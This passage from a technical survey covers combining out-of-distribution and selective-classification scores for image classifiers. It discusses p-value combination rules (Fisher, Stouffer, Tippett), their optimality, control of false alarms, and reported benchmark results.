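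These results depend on POSCOD's unlabelled sample containing the same kind of foreign input as the test set. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a similar method on CIFAR-100, measuring the area under a curve of cost against the share of inputs rejected (lower is better). When both the training sample and the test set contained foreign images of places, their method scored 0.199 and the better version of SIRC scored 0.333. When the training sample contained random internet images and the test set contained house numbers, their method scored 0.289, worse than SIRC's 0.258.

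### Ordinary scores in place of ratios

Most engineers have neither labelled foreign examples nor a suitable unlabelled sample, so they have to use the score from an existing shift detector in place of $g$. The theorem is then of little help, because such a score is rarely on the scale of a likelihood ratio.

Franc and colleagues found that neither SIRC nor sums of ordinary scores were consistently better. On SSB-hard, the best version of SIRC had an area of 16.99 and the best sum had 17.40, both barely below MSP's 17.47. SIRC was also better on NINCO, while sums were better on the other three sets. Replacing the ordinary score with POSCOD's estimate mattered far more than changing the formula, and gave an area of 6.37 on SSB-hard.

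Narasimhan and colleagues used SIRC's second scores in their own rule, treating each as an estimate of $1/g$. With an ImageNet classifier and eight sets of foreign images, the results depended heavily on which score they used.

| Score | Faces | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Optimal form, residual | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.378 |
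| SIRC, $L_1$ norm | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| Optimal form, $L_1$ norm | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.333 |

With the residual score, the optimal form was best on five of the eight sets, including faces, but worse than MSP on two of the others shown here. With the $L_1$ norm, the optimal form was worse than MSP on all eight, while SIRC stayed within 0.012 of MSP on every set. A sum gives a poor second score its full weight, whereas SIRC's multiplier stays near 1 for most inputs, so the second score helps or hurts SIRC less.

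In Heng and Soh's experiments, however, their version of SIRC, which also uses the $L_1$ norm, did much worse than MSP on CLIP. Its average AURC (×100) under semantic shift was 28.4, against 11.6 for MSP, and on ordinary ImageNet images its AURC was 16.3 against 9.08. Heng and Soh do not explain the gap. It is surprising on ordinary images because SIRC's default settings should barely change their ranking. On EVA the difference under semantic shift was small, at 8.96 for SIRC against 8.20 for MSP.

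### One pair of densities for every shift

Heng and Soh argue that hard and foreign inputs do not need separate treatment, because the densities $p_c$ and $p_w$ already include every input the classifier gets right or wrong, whatever its source. They add that SCOD methods usually assume semantic shift and need adapting for covariate shift, where the classifier can still be right on a shifted input.

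The odds formula supports this point. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong on a shifted input at $x$. The odds of a wrong answer become

$$\frac{r(x) + \kappa\,g(x)\,q(x)}{1-r(x) + \kappa\,g(x)\,\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose a picture has $r = 0.1$ and $\kappa g = 4$, so it is four times as likely to be shifted as familiar. If the shifted inputs are animals of unknown species, $q = 1$ and the odds of a wrong answer are 4.6. If they are paintings that the classifier labels as accurately as photographs, $q = 0.1$ and the odds are 0.11. In the second case $g$ cancels, and a selector using the optimal SCOD score would reject correct answers for no benefit.

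The single pair simplifies the problem but doesn't make estimation easier. The density $p_w$ depends on how common shifted inputs are, where they lie and how often the classifier is wrong on them. Δ-MDS and Δ-KNN estimate it from errors on familiar training data, so under semantic shift they approximate $r/(1-r)$ and leave out the term with $g$. They still did well on unknown classes, perhaps because inputs from those classes tend to lie closer to the classifier's errors on familiar data than to its correct predictions. Heng and Soh compared their scores with SIRC but not with the optimal sum, so it remains unclear how much leaving out the term affects performance.

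The single pair also treats a foreign input and an ordinary error as equally harmful. A user who wants to treat foreign inputs as worse, which $\alpha$ and $c$ allow, has to separate the two sources again.

### Two scores with two thresholds

Some engineers keep the two scores separate and accept an input only if it passes a threshold on each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, arguing that it is difficult to reject both hard and foreign inputs with a single score.

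By the lemma, a single score is enough when the estimates of $r$ and $g$ are accurate, and two separate thresholds are generally worse. Suppose a selector accepts inputs with $r \le 0.5$ and $g \le 1$. It accepts an input with $r = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, whose optimal score with a weight of 0.9 on $g$ is 1.40, but rejects one with $r = 0.05$ and $g = 1.1$, whose score is only 1.04. A selector with separate thresholds cannot accept a little more of one risk in exchange for much less of the other. The practical advantage of separate thresholds is that the two scores don't need to be on comparable scales.

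Li, Sha and colleagues found that two scores gave more reliable classifiers than one on OpenOOD, a standard collection of shift benchmarks. Part of this gain is automatic. One of their measures, for example, uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the evaluation data. Adding a second score cannot make this measure worse, because setting the second threshold low enough to accept everything gives the same result as using the first score alone.

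*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, testing MSP against a shift detector called SITN on brain recordings.

| Selector | Coverage, familiar only | Accuracy, familiar only | Coverage, with foreign | Accuracy, with foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |

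MSP improved accuracy on familiar recordings but accepted most of the foreign ones. SITN rejected the foreign recordings but did little to reduce errors on familiar ones. Using both gave the highest accuracy, whether or not foreign recordings were included.

Li, Sha and colleagues report that adding a second score brings clear gains when unknown classes look very different from the known ones, but only marginal gains when they look similar. Franc and colleagues found almost no gain from ordinary scores on SSB-hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet, but POSCOD cut the area there by nearly two-thirds. For similar-looking classes, the main obstacle therefore seems to be estimating $g$, and a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs may help more than a better way of combining existing scores.

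## Combining scores when the alternative is unknown

Before deployment, an engineer often has neither examples of out-of-distribution inputs nor an unlabelled sample from the live system. With in-distribution data alone, the engineer can still put several scores on a common scale, combine them, and limit how many in-distribution inputs the selector rejects. But the engineer cannot determine from these data which combination detects the most out-of-distribution inputs, because that depends on $p_{\text{out}}$.

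### From scores to p-values

The common scale is the p-value, which is an input's rank among in-distribution inputs. With $n$ held-out calibration inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a score $s$ that is higher for safer inputs,

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{j : s(x_j)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 calibration inputs score as low as a new picture or lower, the picture's p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. A small p-value marks an input as suspicious.

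A new in-distribution input is equally likely to take any rank, so its p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Rejecting every input with a p-value of at most 0.05 wrongly rejects about 5% of in-distribution inputs (false alarms). An engineer with labels can instead rank new inputs against correctly classified ones only, and the same threshold then rejects about 5% of the inputs the classifier gets right.

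Ranking removes the scale problem in sums of raw scores. For example, an input gets the same p-value from MSP as from its log-odds. But a p-value measures only how rare such a low score is among familiar inputs, while the likelihood ratio also depends on how common that score is among shifted inputs.

### Three ways to combine p-values

Suppose an input has p-values $p_1,\dots,p_k$ from $k$ scores. Fisher's method adds their logarithms, Stouffer's method adds their z-values $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(p_i)$, and Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value:

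$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^k \ln p_i, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^k z_i, \qquad T = \min_i p_i.$$

An input is suspicious if $F$ is high, or if $Z$ or $T$ is low. Ronald Fisher and L. H. C. Tippett published their methods in the early 1930s. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (Cousins, 2007) traces Stouffer's method to a footnote in a 1949 study of American soldiers.

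If the $k$ p-values are independent for in-distribution inputs, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom, $Z$ is standard normal, and $T$ is at most $t$ with probability $1-(1-t)^k$. We can use these distributions to convert each result back into a single p-value. The table gives these p-values for two inputs.

| P-values of the input | Fisher | Stouffer | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|
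| 0.01 and 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.230 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.190 |

Fisher's method scores the two inputs almost equally, because the products of their p-values are 0.009 and 0.010. With a 5% limit on false alarms, Tippett's method rejects only the first input, Stouffer's rejects only the second, and Fisher's narrowly accepts both. Cousins notes that significant disagreements between methods typically arise when comparing a pair of similar p-values with a pair that has one high and one low.

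### The shift that suits each rule

Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, derived the alternatives for which each rule is a likelihood-ratio test. The derivations are short because an in-distribution p-value has a density of 1 everywhere, so the ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ for a set of p-values is their density among shifted inputs.

For Fisher's method, suppose the p-values of shifted inputs are independent, with density $a\,p^{a-1}$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.5$, 10% of shifted inputs have a p-value below 0.01. Allowing a different $a_i$ for each score, the log-likelihood ratio is

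$$\log\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}} = \sum_{i=1}^k \ln a_i - \sum_{i=1}^k (1-a_i)\ln p_i.$$

If every $a_i$ is the same, this ranks inputs exactly as Fisher's method does. If they differ, the best rule is a sum of logarithms with weights $1-a_i$. A score with $a_i = 1$ cannot detect the shift and gets no weight. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy state the weighted result with weights proportional to $a_i$, which disagrees with this formula.

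Such p-values can arise from distances. If the distance $t$ from a familiar input to the training data is exponentially distributed with mean 1, its p-value is $e^{-t}$. If the distances for shifted inputs are also exponentially distributed, but with a larger mean $1/a$, their p-values have the density above. Fisher's method then sums the distances.

If the z-values in Stouffer's method are independent with variance 1, and the shift lowers each mean by the same amount $\mu$, the log-likelihood ratio is $-\mu\sum_i z_i$ minus a constant. If the shift lowers the means by different amounts $\mu_i$, the best weights are the $\mu_i$.

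Tippett's method suits a shift that shows up in only one score. Suppose the shift lowers one z-value by $\mu$, and each of the $k$ scores is equally likely to be the affected one. The likelihood ratio is then an average of the $k$ separate ratios,

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-\mu z_i-\mu^2/2}.$$

The ratios add for the same reason as with hard and foreign inputs. When $\mu$ is large, the lowest z-value dominates the sum, so the ranking approaches that of Tippett's method. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy found an alternative for which Tippett's method is exactly optimal, but it requires every other p-value to be uniform between the smallest and 1. They consider this so artificial that the method is "very difficult to justify in practice". The average of ratios provides a better, though approximate, justification for the method.

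The next table gives the share of shifted inputs that each method catches at a 5% false alarm rate, for two independent scores with normally distributed z-values.

| Effect of the shift on the mean z-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall by 2 | 86% | 88% | 77% |
| One falls by 3, the other stays the same | 83% | 68% | 86% |
| One falls by 1, the other rises by 1 | 11% | 5% | 17% |

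Fisher's method always ranks second of the three here. In the last row, the two changes cancel in Stouffer's sum, so the detection rate of his method on shifted inputs is no higher than its false-alarm rate.

### Birnbaum's result

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, showed that no single method of combination is optimal in general. A rule is monotone if, whenever it rejects an input, it also rejects any input whose p-values are all as low or lower. Fisher's, Stouffer's and Tippett's methods are all monotone, as are many others. Birnbaum showed that each monotone rule is the best possible against some alternative. He also concluded, in a passage quoted by Cousins, that no further reasonable criterion could narrow the choice.

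The choice therefore has to be based on knowledge of the likely shifts. Fisher's method seemed somewhat more evenly sensitive to the alternatives of interest in most of the problems Birnbaum examined, which fits the table above.

*Tables with Critical Values for the Meta-Analysis of Genuine and Fake p-Values* (2024) cites a result that Fisher's method is optimal for combining independent tests under mild conditions. Optimal here means that the combined p-value shrinks as fast as possible as each test receives more data, and Cousins points out that many other methods also meet this criterion. This criterion is of little use to a selector that must judge one input at a time.

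Birnbaum also assumed that under the alternative, small p-values are at least as common as larger ones. Some scores break this assumption. For example, the density model trained on clothes would give most handwritten digits large p-values, which a monotone rule counts as evidence that the input is in-distribution. Reversing the score would fix this, but we cannot tell from in-distribution data that it needs reversing.

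### Dependent scores and false alarms

Scores for the same input are rarely independent. In the extreme case where two scores are identical, applying the formulas for independent p-values with a 5% limit on false alarms gives a false alarm rate of 9.3% with Fisher's method, 12.2% with Stouffer's and 2.5% with Tippett's. Tippett's method stays within the limit but catches fewer shifted inputs than it could at a 5% false alarm rate.

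A simple remedy is to treat $F$, $Z$ or $T$ as a new score and set its threshold on held-out in-distribution inputs. This limits false alarms no matter how the original scores depend on one another. A second remedy, Brown's method, replaces Fisher's chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one that accounts for the correlations. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) points out that Brown's method changes the threshold but not the ranking, so it cannot improve the AUROC.

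Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a guarantee for scores with any kind of dependence. Their procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and flags the input if, for some $i$, the $i$-th lowest satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{\alpha\, i}{k\,(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k\right)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the limit on false alarms. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ allows for dependence, and the factor $1+\epsilon$ allows for errors in p-values estimated from a finite calibration set. Magesh and colleagues prove that, if the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ with a probability the user chooses. An ordinary conformal guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets.

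This protection makes the test much stricter. With 11 scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, a single score can trigger an alarm on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0015. The older Bonferroni rule, which compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $\alpha/k$, would use a threshold of 0.0091. Bonferroni also allows for any dependence between the p-values, but it requires them to be exact.

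Magesh and colleagues stress that the detection rate cannot be guaranteed in this way without information about the shifts, so they measured that rate. They combined Mahalanobis and Gram scores from several network layers with one energy score. A Gram score checks whether correlations between features fall outside the range seen in training, and the energy score is a smooth version of the largest logit. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10 photographs, and the shifted images came from four other datasets. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across those four datasets at a 10% false alarm rate.

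| Score | ResNet34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram, summed over layers | 92–96% | 80–90% |
| Energy | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| All scores, combined by the procedure | 97–98% | 95–98% |

The combination was much steadier than any of the three scores alone. Part of the gain comes from using more layers, since combining only the Mahalanobis scores from five layers of ResNet34 gave 88–98%. The procedure also beat a majority vote among the scores, which reached 81–91% on ResNet34. Magesh and colleagues did not compare the procedure with Fisher's or Stouffer's method.

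### Combining fourteen detectors

Dadalto and colleagues compared seven combination rules on eight sets of shifted images. They computed 14 scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and converted them to p-values before combining them. The average AUROC was 89.8% for Fisher's method, 89.6% for Stouffer's and 88.5% for Tippett's. The best single score, MaxCos, had 88.4%, and the worst, the Mahalanobis score, had 69.6%.

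The choice between Fisher's and Stouffer's methods made little difference here, as did much of the theory. A plain average of the scores, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, gave 89.3%. Combining scores helped mainly by avoiding bad failures. Fisher's method ranked among the top four on every dataset, while each single score did poorly on some. On Textures, however, MaxCos alone reached 98.4%, compared with 97.2% for Tippett's method and 96.4% for Fisher's.

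Adding more scores did not always help. Dadalto and colleagues searched all subsets using the test results and found four scores whose combination averaged 91.4%. An engineer without shifted examples could not have selected those four, and the best subset differed between easy and hard shifts.

### Estimating the shift from the input itself

Stouffer's method assumes that a shift lowers every score equally. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, assume only that it lowers the mean of each z-value by at least some small amount $\epsilon$. The actual reductions are unknown, so there is no single likelihood ratio to compute. They use a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which fills in the reductions that best fit the input being tested. For each score, the best-fitting mean is $z_i$ itself or $-\epsilon$, whichever is lower. The combined score, with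 lower values more suspicious, is then

$$t(z) = \sum_{i=1}^k h(z_i), \qquad h(z) = \begin{cases} -z^2/2 & \text{if } z < -\epsilon,\\[2pt] \epsilon z + \epsilon^2/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Very low z-values lower the score sharply because they are squared, while high ones raise it only slightly. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the value Reehorst and Schniter used, the input with p-values of 0.01 and 0.9 scores −2.35, and the input with two p-values of 0.1 scores −1.64. The rule therefore agrees with Tippett's that the first input is more suspicious, but it uses all the scores.

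The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not guarantee that this rule is optimal, because the rule fits the alternative to each input after seeing it. Reehorst and Schniter cite a proof that the rule is optimal in a worst-case sense when $\epsilon = 0$, but they chose a positive $\epsilon$ because it worked slightly better in an experiment with CIFAR-100 as the shifted data.

The rules were tested on 24 scores, six for each of four rotations of an image. In the harder test, the networks trained on nine CIFAR-10 classes and the tenth was the unknown class. The table gives average AUROC.

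| Test | Generalised test | Fisher | Stouffer | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against four other datasets | 0.968 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.955 |
| House numbers against four other datasets | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.988 |
| One CIFAR-10 class unknown, mean of ten | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.816 |

The generalised test had the highest average each time, by a small margin. The results for individual classes illustrate Birnbaum's point. Among these four rules, Tippett's was best when the unknown class was cars, deer or trucks, Stouffer's was best for planes, cats, dogs and ships, and the generalised test was best for the other three. For cars, Tippett's had an AUROC of 0.641 and Stouffer's had 0.585. For dogs, Tippett's had 0.799 and Stouffer's had 0.851.

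Using only four of the 24 scores raised the generalised test's average on unknown classes from 0.824 to 0.845. The other 20 were much weaker on this task, and the test could not account for this.

The test's model treats the z-values as independent, although Reehorst and Schniter did not expect them to be. They also tried a version that used the correlations between z-values on in-distribution inputs. Its average AUROC was lower, at 0.931 instead of 0.968 for CIFAR-10 and 0.979 instead of 0.993 for house numbers. Weights that account for correlation are optimal for Gaussian scores when the mean gaps and covariances are known, but here the engineer must guess the covariance for shifted inputs and fit the means. These weights also put less emphasis on directions in which in-distribution z-values vary a lot, and in these experiments those directions tended to be the most useful for detecting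 shifts.

The dependence does not affect the limit on false alarms. The threshold is set from the combined scores of held-out in-distribution inputs, with a safety margin calculated as in the umbrella algorithm. With 1,000 such inputs and a 5% limit that should hold with 90% probability, the threshold rejects 40 of them instead of 50.

### Letting one encoder raise the alarm

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) uses Tippett's method because different networks seemed to detect different shifts. The system has three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50), which are pretrained networks that each turn an image into a list of features. For each encoder, Bhuyan trained two diffusion models to estimate the density of in-distribution features, one on the raw features and one on standardised features. The system processes a new image in four steps.

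1. Convert the log-density from each of the six models to a p-value.
2. Take the smaller of the two p-values for each encoder.
3. Convert that minimum to a p-value again, because the smaller of two uniform numbers is not itself uniform.
4. Take the smallest result over the three encoders, and reject the image if it is below a threshold set on in-distribution data.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. For each encoder, it shows one of the two density models.

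| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| Fusion of all three | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

The best encoder beats the fusion on every shift, but it is a different encoder each time. The fusion's AUROC is 0.02 to 0.03 below the best encoder's, but the fusion avoids results as low as DINOv2's 0.569. Removing an encoder that is weak on a given shift usually helps on that shift. Without ResNet-50, the fusion's AUROC rises from 0.943 to 0.953 on CIFAR-100 but falls from 0.961 to 0.834 on corrupted images.

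Bhuyan proves that the minimum of the encoders' p-values detects at least as many shifted inputs as any single encoder at the same threshold. This holds for any distribution because the minimum is below the threshold whenever any of the p-values is. But the minimum also raises more false alarms at that threshold. With three independent encoders and a threshold of 0.05, 14.3% of in-distribution inputs would trigger an alarm. Reducing that rate to 5% requires lowering the threshold to 0.017, where the minimum can detect fewer shifted inputs than the best encoder does at 0.05.

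Bhuyan notes that the formal guarantee for Tippett's method assumes independent p-values, while the encoders' rank correlations on in-distribution data were between 0.17 and 0.39. This dependence is less of a problem because the final threshold is set using the combined score on held-out data, not the formula.

The fusion did less well with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. Its AUROC on house numbers was 0.806, compared with 0.903 for CLIP alone, because the other two encoders often assigned high densities to house numbers. Bhuyan did not try Fisher's or Stouffer's method on the same p-values, so the results support combining the encoders but not Tippett's method in particular.

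In-distribution data gave some indication of which encoder would fail. Bhuyan blurred CIFAR-10 images, added noise, and measured how far each model's average log-density fell. Ranking the six density models by the size of this drop gave exactly the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted images. Altering the images this way amounts to guessing $p_{\text{out}}$, and the guess was good here because the real shift consisted of similar corruptions.
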